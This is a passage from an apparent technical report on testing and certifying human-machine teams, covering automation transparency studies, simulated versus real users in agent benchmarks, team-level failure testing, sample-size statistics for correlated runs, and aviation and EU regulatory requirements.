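In the first experiment, mentioned earlier, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding the age of a report, which was open to interpretation, made them more complacent again. It also worsened their performance and made their trust a poorer match for the agent's reliability. A participant who learns that a report of danger is six hours old has to decide whether the danger has passed, and may find it easier to let the agent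 decide.

In the second experiment, where participants also had information about the proposed route, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation may therefore be most useful to people who have no other way to check the advice.

Wright and colleagues counted wrong proposals that people accepted separately from right ones that they rejected. In the drone experiment mentioned earlier, by Chien and colleagues (2020), explanations doubled compliance with re-routing proposals, but a compliance rate alone cannot show whether people accepted more right proposals or more wrong ones. If acceptance rose from 40 to 80 per cent and every proposal was right, the explanations would have reduced disuse. If half the proposals were wrong, the same rise would mean people were accepting at least 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

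### Two ways of pooling the evidence

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined the results of many experiments and found large benefits. Short reports the sizes of these effects in standard deviations.

| Change with more transparency | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |
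| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Errors fell both when the automation worked and when it failed, but by less than half as much when it failed. This broadly agrees with the vehicle experiments, in which transparency mainly helped people accept correct advice. Oddly, dependence rose most during failures, when people should have depended on the machine less. The figures for errors and dependence may come from different experiments.

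Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, is more sceptical and finds little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in the analysis by Sargent and colleagues, but argues that transparency experiments often test such different things that averaging them makes little sense. Rajabiyazdi's own review grouped 46 eligible experiments by how many types of information the display added. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from one such group of ten comparable studies that transparency improves performance on average.

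These conclusions are more compatible than they look. Ten studies may be too few to detect a real benefit, and an average benefit across 81 mixed studies is weak evidence about any one design. Suppose the average effect is an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations, but the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 95 per cent of designs would then have effects between −0.3 and +1.3, and roughly one in ten would make performance worse. Anyone approving a particular display needs to know this range as well as the average.

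Publication bias could also affect both analyses, because experiments that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the individual studies.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "transparent", which described a different addition to the display in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the transparent display added | What the person had to do | Effect |
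|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The program's ratings and calculations | One choice at a time | More right advice accepted; no more wrong advice rejected |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Reasons for a new route, then ambiguous details | Choose routes and look for targets | Reasons reduced complacency; ambiguous details increased it |
| Vogl and colleagues | Estimated workload and thresholds | Four tasks at once | Better foresight, poorer understanding |

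The bar charts helped participants with the decision they were making. The aviators' panel explained why the program might take over a task, but not how to tune a radio or balance fuel. It also gave the aviators one more thing to look at while four other tasks needed attention.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared vehicle decisions made within 25 seconds with decisions made within 12. Accuracy was lower and workload higher under the shorter limit. High transparency improved accuracy but did not eliminate the harm from time pressure. A display that passes a test with ample time may therefore be inadequate in an emergency.

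People also differ in how much they benefit. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for participants who were better at controlling their attention. Most experiments on the vehicle task used students, who had about two hours to learn and perform it. Experienced operators might do better, and the 2024 paper lists studies of experts that generally found benefits. One of these studies, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 ship's navigators. But experience is not the whole explanation, because the Army aviators were also experts and their results were mixed.

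In an earlier experiment described in the 2024 paper, participants knew whether the program was highly reliable or not. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when its reliability was low, but not when it was high. This complicates testing because people may check a machine that is wrong one time in four much more carefully than one that is wrong one time in a thousand. An experiment with many errors gives a better estimate of the correct rejection rate, but that rate may be higher than it would be in service, so testing for rare failures needs different methods.

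Telling people to be careful may not improve their decisions. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust did not match the quality of the advice received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not make their decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency.

### Testing more than advice

Almost all of these experiments test how people respond to a machine. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found that participants responded to a machine's proposals, supervised it or monitored it. Few of the experiments described here used a machine that required more than a decision from the person, or that had a model of the person that could be wrong. The aviators' program came closest, because it acted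 on an estimate of their workload and could take over their tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits shrink as the machine does more. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped people working with automation of individual components in a complex system. A further experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that took control and carried out procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in applying the principle to machines that act as agents.

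A test of a human-autonomy team should also vary what the person tells the machine. On the moor, researchers could compare searches in which the operator's "busy" and "free" entries reach the aircraft with searches in which they don't. They would measure how many questions go unanswered, how long possible finds wait for a decision, and how much work the entries create. They could also introduce wrong entries, such as "free" when the operator is on the radio, to see whether anyone notices and corrects them.

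Researchers can use the same two rates to measure the aircraft's responses to the operator. Suppose each operator gives 40 orders from a script, and eight contain deliberate mistakes, such as a search area that overlaps closed airspace. Researchers can count how many of the 32 sound orders the aircraft carries out without a needless question, and how many of the eight faulty ones it challenges. They also need to record what the operator does after each challenge, because a warning that the operator dismisses does not prevent the mistake.

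## Testing the team as a whole

In most of the transparency experiments, a machine gave advice and a person responded. In a test of the whole team, both act, each can mislead or rescue the other, and testers judge the joint result. Such tests are slow and expensive because they need people. Developers can test the machine alone thousands of times overnight, so they need to know how well those results predict what the team will do.

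### From solo scores to team scores

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger.

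A verifier who knew that a machine was right 90 per cent of the time therefore couldn't assume the team would be right at least as often. But the AI systems in those experiments are several generations old. Also, in most of the experiments people made decisions with a machine's help, which is more like using the runway aid than working with the autonomous co-pilot.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied machines that do half the work themselves. They begin with a small example of why cooperation differs from competition. In a competitive game, a machine that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistake, scoring 7 points instead of 3. In a cooperative game, the machine tries for the 8 points it could earn with a perfect partner, but both end up with 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

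One experiment used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with a computer model that imitated human players. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with a partner who didn't. An agent trained with a separate model of human play did better.

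Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around an inflexible partner, which the imitation model couldn't do.

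A high score with a copy may therefore reflect a habit that only the copies share. Varying both the partners and the kitchens during training can reduce this problem. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained this way coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than agents from earlier methods did. In the paper's test with people, 73 participants each played with six kinds of agent in random order. This comparison is more sensitive than one in which each person plays with a single agent, because a skilled player raises every agent's score.

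### Guiding a user who also acts

Language models have made it easier to measure the gap between solo and team performance. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a test in which an agent helps a customer whose phone isn't working. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can change settings on the phone, such as aeroplane mode. Another language model plays the customer. A run passes if the simulated phone works at the end, regardless of what the two told each other.

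Barres and colleagues also let the agent do the same tasks alone, with control of both the account and the phone.

| | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 52% | 67% |
| Agent guiding a user | 34% | 42% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 18 | 25 |

The solo scores ranked the two models correctly but overstated the gap between them, which was 15 points alone and 8 in the team. In a third version, the agent received the correct list of steps in advance and only had to get the customer to carry out their part. Both models did better than when they had to work out the steps themselves, and o4-mini improved more. Comparing the three versions helps testers distinguish poor reasoning from poor coordination, and a developer could run the same comparison on a co-pilot.

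Newer models have nearly closed this gap between working alone and guiding a user. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 per cent for guiding a user. Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore do at most 0.7 percentage points better alone.

This is strong evidence that current models can guide the simulated customer, though real customers may be harder to guide. When Barres and colleagues checked 50 of the phone conversations by hand, they found that the simulated customer had made errors in eight, three of them serious enough to prevent success. If such errors had remained as common, no agent could have scored 99 per cent. The simulated customer was therefore probably more reliable when the leading models were tested than when the 2025 models were, which may explain some of the improvement.

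### Simulated people and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how 31 simulated users and 451 people worked with the same agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. The language models tested as judges also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. For a verifier, the less frequent objections matter most, because a person who says "that's not what I asked for" is one of the team's safeguards.

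In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so a verifier can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

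Testers can at least check that a simulated user follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, although it measures how well that user follows its script, not how much it resembles a person. A simulated user that follows its script helps testers find faults, because they can repeat a conversation exactly after a repair, but evidence about how often real teams succeed has to come from people.

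The channel between the partners can also affect performance. *τ-Voice* gives customer-service tasks to agents that listen and speak. With realistic background noise and varied accents, the agents kept only 30 to 45 per cent of the success rate that text agents achieved. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says in its own account, *τ-voice*, that the 278 tasks, the tools and the scoring are identical to those for text. The models differ, so some of the loss may come from weaker reasoning in the voice models, but a team that will talk by radio still needs to be tested by radio.

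### Choosing scenarios and partners

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the most detailed official guidance on such tests. It describes the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", and says that current test methods don't account for people and machines working as partners. It covers machines that act in the physical world, such as the search aircraft on the moor, but excludes decision aids such as the runway scheduler.

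By the guidebook's estimate, an autonomous system could face billions or even trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, threats and teammates. Testers have to choose which to test, and the hazard analysis is the natural place to start. For the moor, one scenario might combine fog, a busy operator and a possible find. In another, the rescue helicopter might arrive while the aircraft is changing its route.

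Testers also need scenarios that nobody has singled out as dangerous. Visibility, operator workload, radio link quality and operator experience, with three settings each, give 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings, such as thick fog with a novice operator, but only 36 of the 108 combinations of three settings. Testers must therefore check that the tests include any dangerous combination of three that the hazard analysis identifies.

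Computer searches can help to find the rest. The guidebook describes programs that run a simulation many times to find where a small change in conditions sharply changes the result. If the aircraft finds nearly every walker at 400 metres' visibility but only half of them at 350, live tests should concentrate on that range. The search results are reliable only if the simulation, including its simulated operator, is accurate.

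The choice of partners deserves as much care as the choice of weather. Barres and colleagues gave some of their simulated customers one of two personalities: a 41-year-old office administrator who asks questions and confirms each instruction, or a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and volunteers no information. Agents did better with the administrator. With customers who had no specified personality, they did about as well as with the librarian, or worse, so a neutral partner isn't necessarily easy to work with.

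On the moor, testers could recruit experienced drone pilots, mountain rescuers who have never flown one, and people returning to the job after six months away. They should include both people who distrust the aircraft and people who like it. Some operators should be new to the aircraft, and others should have worked with it long enough to form habits. If every participant comes from the developer's staff, testers will learn little about other operators.

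### Making things go wrong on purpose

Some dangerous situations are too rare to wait for, so testers have to create them. The guidebook calls this failure path testing. Its examples are mostly software problems, such as invalid inputs, lost connections and crashes, along with user mistakes. A team test must also include failures of attention and understanding.

| What fails | How testers cause it on the moor | What they look for |
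|---|---|---|
| Machine | Freeze the infrared picture while the rest of the display keeps updating | How long it takes for anyone to notice, and whether the aircraft keeps reporting areas as covered |
| Person | Call the operator away by radio for three minutes just before a possible find | Whether the aircraft keeps the find on its list, and whether the operator returns to it |
| Link | Delay every message by 20 seconds | Whether the display marks reports as out of date, and whether the operator tries to veto a turn that has already happened |
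| Person and link together | Let the operator order a recall, then cut the link before the confirmation arrives | Whether each partner knows what the other now believes |

Testers should record recovery as well as failure. A crew that notices the frozen picture after 20 seconds and searches the affected area again has recovered from the fault. Another crew might happen to find the walker elsewhere without noticing the fault. If testers scored only the outcome, they would rate the two crews alike.

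Most runs should contain no planted failure, since people check a machine more carefully when they expect it to fail. Failures that could cause a crash should be tested in a simulator. The guidebook recommends combining live tests (real people using real equipment), virtual tests (real people using simulated equipment) and constructive tests (simulated people using simulated equipment).

### Measuring teamwork as well as results

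In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) at the Institute for Defense Analyses propose measures for teams and argue that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its members alone. They base this on earlier research and offer no new experiment, but the *Overcooked* results support it. They sort the measures into three groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

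| Group | What it covers | Possible measures on the moor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team could do before it started | Whether operator and aircraft have compatible maps; whether the operator can state who may change the route |
| Interaction | How the partners worked together | Share of important facts passed on before the other asked; time during which the operator was wrong about the aircraft's mode |
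| Performance | What the team decided and achieved | Time taken to find the walker; areas wrongly reported as covered |

Wojton and colleagues warn that a team may complete its mission even if one partner performs poorly. For example, the operator may have quietly made up for an aircraft that kept choosing bad routes. This weakness will show when the operator is busier, and only the interaction measures would reveal it before then.

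They also want testers to measure both partners on matching scales. Testers who examine the operator's attention and judgement should also examine how the machine processes information and makes decisions. The guidebook similarly recommends building in tools that record what the machine perceived and why it acted.

Questionnaires are not enough on their own, according to the guidebook. An operator who says "we worked well together" may not know what the aircraft did not report. Measures of interaction can also mislead. More messages may mean better coordination or a crew struggling to understand each other, so testers need to show that a measure is linked to results before basing a requirement on it.

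### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

The experiment in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers, 2018) shows what these measures can add. Three-member crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator knew the route and the restrictions at each target. The pilot controlled height and speed. The photographer needed a suitable height and speed for a good picture, then had to tell the others when they could move on. Each member needed information from the others to do the job, and they communicated by typed messages.

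The researchers compared 30 crews, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. The first was a computer program built on ACT-R, a model of human thinking. The second was a volunteer who, like the rest of the crew, was new to the task. The third was a trained experimenter who made sure the crew shared information at the right time, asking for it if necessary. Each crew flew five missions.

Crews with the synthetic pilot had about the same overall mission score as all-volunteer crews. But they dealt with each target less efficiently, and the crews with the experimenter did best. An evaluator who looked only at the mission score would have concluded that the program was a fair replacement for a novice.

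In *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) used crew members' messages to count how often they passed on information unasked and how often they requested it. Crews with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human crews. Passing on information unasked was associated with better situation awareness and performance. The synthetic pilot was poor at anticipating what the others needed, and the people working with it also tended to volunteer less information.

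With only ten crews of each kind, the similar mission scores don't prove that the synthetic pilot was as good as a novice. The experimenter also knew the task well, which may explain part of the success of the experimenter's crews. The link between volunteering information and performance is a correlation, and good crews may just have more time to write. The synthetic pilot could understand only a limited range of messages, which may have discouraged people from writing to it. A modern language model wouldn't have that limitation, but a new test is needed to show whether it would send information at the right moment.

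The design is still a good model for a verifier. It gave each team member information that the others needed, and compared the machine with both an ordinary human partner and a very good one, the experimenter. The second comparison is especially useful because it indicates how much better a crew could do if its pilot coordinated well. Without it, a machine that matched a group of novices might have looked as good as anyone could expect.

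### How many runs are enough?

If a machine completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. A machine with failure rate *p* completes 1,000 runs without failing with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* = 0.003. A higher rate would make a failure-free result even less likely, so testers can rule it out with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

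Team tests rarely produce independent runs. Suppose 20 crews complete 50 runs each, again without a failure. A crew that has learned to double-check every order will do so in all 50 of its runs, so the fiftieth adds less information than a first run with a new crew. Statisticians describe this similarity by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs with the same crew are no more alike than runs with different crews, and 1 if they always turn out the same. With *N* runs in total and *m* per crew:

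equivalent number of independent runs = *N* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 runs count as about 93 independent runs (1,000 ÷ 10.8). The failure rate could then be as high as 3.2 per cent, more than ten times the limit for the machine alone.

| Test without a failure (ρ = 0.2 within crews) | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, independent runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
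| 20 crews, 50 runs each | 1,000 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 20 crews, 200 runs each | 4,000 | 98 | 3.0% |
| 100 crews, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 357 | 0.8% |

Quadrupling the number of runs with the same 20 crews adds almost nothing. However many runs these crews complete, the results can never count as more than 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 independent runs. Recruiting more crews helps much more, but it costs more because each crew needs training.

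These limits are approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty in an average and is less exact for rare failures. Testers also have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests or a related measure, such as near misses, because runs without failures can't show how crews differ. If ρ were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the limit for 20 crews with 50 runs each would be about 1 per cent. Testers should therefore report the limit for several plausible correlations.

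Repeating the same task creates a similar problem. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4 per cent of single attempts at a newer set of customer-service tasks that require searching through documents. It succeeded in all four of four attempts on 20.6 per cent of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 37.4 per cent chance of success, that figure would be only about 2 per cent. Evidently, some tasks are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard, so testers learn more from new tasks than from further repetitions.

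The same applies to simulated people. A thousand conversations with one language model playing the operator are more like a thousand runs by one crew than one run by each of a thousand crews.

### Letting proof, simulation and experiment correct one another

Live runs are expensive, so testers need to get more from them by adding other evidence. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does this for BERT 2, a robot that hands a person a table leg. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The person answers, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling.

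The researchers set two possible requirements, a 95 per cent success rate for a factory and a 60 per cent success rate for a research laboratory. They estimated the rate in three ways and revised their models when the estimates differed.

| Step | Evidence | Successful handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal model with estimated sensor accuracy | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 100 simulated handovers | 80% |
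| 3 | 100 handovers to ten volunteers | 88% |
| 4 | 500 simulated handovers after corrections | 87.8% |
| 5 | Formal model after corrections | 88.0% |

The simulated robot dropped the leg in 20 per cent of attempts, a failure that the formal model had left out. The real gripper dropped it in only 3 of 100 tests. The live handovers then revealed two common faults that the simulation had missed. The robot sometimes failed to sense a gentle pull, and sometimes lost track of where the leg was.

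After Webster and colleagues corrected the simulation, one of its 500 runs crashed because a motion-planning program didn't respond in time. The crash never occurred in the 100 live handovers, but a fault that occurs once in 500 runs could easily not appear in 100. It may also have been a quirk of the simulation. They included the crash in the formal model as a precaution.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model at first made no difference, and it still predicted almost 100 per cent. The model let the sensors keep taking readings until they got one right. The measured error rates, however, were for whole handovers, so the researchers changed the model to allow one result per sensor. They then added the chance of a dropped leg and of a crash. The final prediction is simply the chance that none of the four faults occurs:

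0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

Agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the simulation and the formal model to match the volunteers' results. A proper test would check whether the models can predict the results of a new experiment with different people or a different object.

The live results also illustrate the problem of repeated runs. Each volunteer did ten handovers; four people succeeded every time, while one succeeded only six times. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of practice or of experience with robots, but individuals can still differ for other reasons. A standard calculation from their figures gives a correlation of about 0.09 between handovers by the same person, so the 100 handovers give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The true success rate could plausibly lie between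 77 and 94 per cent, compared with 80 to 93 if the handovers were independent. The robot still appears to miss the factory requirement narrowly.

The most serious gap concerns a different requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The formal model satisfied it with a probability of 1, and the simulation passed all 53 tests of it. But the person in the formal model is always ready, and its sensors never report readiness by mistake. The simulation judged readiness by the robot's sensors, and its 53 tests match the 53 in which a sensor had failed to register a person who was ready. In the live experiment, every volunteer was ready every time, so the experiment never tested the requirement. To test whether the robot would drop a table leg when someone isn't ready, the researchers would have to ask some volunteers to look away or leave the leg alone.

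## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and re-verifying after a change

Someone has to decide whether a team is fit for use even though proofs, logs and trials leave gaps, as the table-leg experiment did. In regulated fields, an approving authority decides, using rules mostly written before machines worked as teammates. The decision can go out of date, because a software update may change which mistakes the machine makes without changing what its human partner expects.

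### US aviation rules

14 CFR 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), requires the maker of a large aircraft to show that trained crew can safely do every task the equipment is meant for. The crew must get the information they need, clearly and in a way that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors they are likely to make with it.

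A companion rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers failures. In the version that took effect in 2024, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, the permitted frequency falls as the consequences become more serious. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which by convention means about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The aircraft must also alert the crew to unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

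Neogi and colleagues argue that 25.1302 and its counterparts for other aircraft assume the aircraft is a tool of the pilot. Their wording fits a team badly in several places. The rule on errors concerns the crew's mistakes with the equipment, but a machine teammate can also be mistaken about the crew. The limits on frequency apply to failures, but an aircraft and a helicopter that both climb to avoid each other may collide even though nothing has failed. The rule also leaves unclear what "predictable" means for a machine that chooses its own actions. An applicant might argue that a machine is predictable if it always announces its next action in time, even when nobody could have guessed that action beforehand.

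The industry standards that manufacturers use to show compliance with 25.1309 have a similar problem. They require analysts to describe how the crew will respond to each failure, and a separate human factors team predicts those responses. For a conventional cockpit, the team can draw on decades of experience. Neogi and colleagues expect new kinds of teaming to produce many more responses that only new experiments can establish. They also found no agreed industry guidance on how to validate the predictions. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to address this gap, and by May 2025 a subcommittee had begun drafting reports.

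An applicant has some room to propose other evidence. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on 25.1309, describes acceptable ways to show compliance but states that they are not the only ones.

### Europe's category for teams

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels, the second of which is human-AI teaming. At Level 1, the machine assists while the person decides and acts. At Level 2, the machine can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the machine has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration.

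| | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person's own, with the machine helping | Shared |
| Division of tasks | Fixed in advance | Can change during operation, within set bounds |
| Shared situation awareness | Not implied | Needed |
| Communication | Feedback on the machine's decisions and actions, but otherwise not essential | Essential |

In EASA's example of collaboration, the pilot and machine manage a descent together. The machine controls speed, and the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude without touching the throttles. Both may do the same task at different times, but never at once. This rule prevents overlapping authority, but it doesn't prevent times when neither has authority over a task.

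Some of the systems described earlier fit this division less clearly. The co-pilot that monitors position sensors has a fixed set of tasks, so it would apparently count as cooperation. Yet the proof of its safety depended on the agent's alerts and the pilot's answers. A verifier should therefore not test communication less thoroughly just because a system is labelled Level 2A.

At both levels, the concept paper calls for applicants to list every user, with their role, responsibilities and assumed training, and to describe who does what, including when the machine is not working properly. Explanations must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing.

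None of this was binding law by September 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards and penalties). Comments on the draft closed on August 12.

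EASA deals with part of the uncertainty by restricting where machine learning can be used. Under the 2024 paper, it will at first accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only in software and hardware below the two highest levels of criticality. So evidence that is enough for a display of nearby traffic may not be enough for flight controls.

### Weapons, and the EU's AI Act

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to an unarmed search aircraft. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires realistic testing, and some weapons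 need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that current assurance methods, including the department's main system safety standard, are inadequate for human-machine teams. Commanders remain responsible for what a team does, so they may refuse to use even a capable machine if they cannot trust it. The summary also says that no method connects the properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify. That is slightly too strong, since the co-pilot's contracts did this for one small system.

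Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, instructions covering its capabilities, limits and accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Both articles mainly concern information and control for people. Neither sets out what a machine must know about its human partner, so complying with both would cover only the machine-to-person half of a team's communication.

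*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Aviation follows a different route, because Article 108 brings the Act's requirements into aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for its new rules, makes meeting those requirements an objective. Aircraft makers therefore need to follow EASA's timetable as well as the Act's.

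### What a verifier should be able to claim

These authorities use different terms, but a verifier can organise the evidence for any of them around six claims. The last column matters as much as the middle one because a reviewer should look for what would defeat a claim before accepting it.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner shares what the other needs | A list of messages that engineers have checked against the hazard analysis; logs showing that each trigger produced its message | An incident in which a partner needed something missing from the list |
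| The information is true | Comparison of reports with independent measurements and logged actions; calibration in each kind of condition | A good overall rate that conceals a poor one in fog |
| It arrives in time | Delay from event to display, including the slowest cases | Late messages that cluster where action is most urgent |
| The recipient understands it | Operators can state, unaided, what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next; the machine's copy of an order matches the order | Only the developer's staff took the test |
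| The recipient acts on it correctly | Separate rates for accepting right information and rejecting wrong information; unannounced drills | People catch familiar errors but miss unfamiliar ones |
| If any of this fails, the outcome is still safe | Proof that the fallback works; whole-team tests with planted failures | The fallback needs the same sensor, radio link or person that has failed |

The first five claims form a chain. If each holds in 95 per cent of cases, and they fail independently, all five hold in only 77 per cent. The last claim, that the fallback works, has to cover the other 23 per cent. If a requirement allows one unsafe outcome in 10,000 cases, the fallback may fail only about once in every 2,300 times the team needs it, a far stricter target than for any other claim. Engineers can relax that target by making the first five claims hold more often, but they should not assume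 that failures are independent, because a storm could delay a message, make it less accurate and distract the person who has to read it.

Flying home automatically is a good fallback for an aircraft that loses contact, because it does not depend on the failed link. Relying on the operator to notice a problem is a poor fallback when the operator has misunderstood a report.

### Whether the person can step in

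Many safety arguments end with a person taking over. Neogi and colleagues say the person then needs time to respond, enough situation awareness to know what is wrong, and the skill to correct it. If any of these is missing, analysts may not be able to count on the person at all in the safety analysis. In an aircraft with eight rotors, for instance, a catastrophic fault in the software that controls them might leave even an alert pilot unable to do anything useful.

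Designers may give the machine every task it does well, which leaves the person with little reason to follow the situation and little practice at the skills an emergency requires. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations.

Testers can introduce a fault without warning after a long uneventful period, while the operator is busy with something else. They should record when the operator notices, whether the operator knows which partner has control, and whether the response works. An operator who notices too late may need an earlier alert, one who notices but misjudges the machine's mode needs a clearer display, and one who understands the problem but handles it badly needs practice. Testers should repeat the exercise with people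 who have used the machine for months, since skills may fade.

Drills should include some faults that have no written procedure. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of the incidents, and more than 45 per cent of those malfunctions had no checklist, so pilots dealt with a malfunction without one in roughly a quarter of the incidents. A drill that tests only whether operators follow the manual would not show how they handle such faults.

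### When a better machine makes a worse team

Evidence about a team applies to a particular machine and to people who have learned how it behaves. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the old version of a machine makes 100 errors and the person catches 80. The new version makes only 70, but 40 are of a kind the person has not seen before.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 (80 caught) | 30 (24 caught) |
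| New kinds of error | 0 | 40 (10 caught) |
| Machine's errors in total | 100 | 70 |
| **Errors left uncorrected** | **20** | **36** |

The machine's error rate has fallen from 10 to 7 per cent, but the team's has risen from 2 to 3.6 per cent. The person is as careful as before and still catches four in five of the familiar errors. To match the old team's error rate, the person would have to catch 26 of the 40 new errors in every 1,000 cases.

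Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, demonstrated this effect with a game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, advised by an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. They could accept its answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or obtain the correct answer themselves for no reward. Accepting every answer would earn nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

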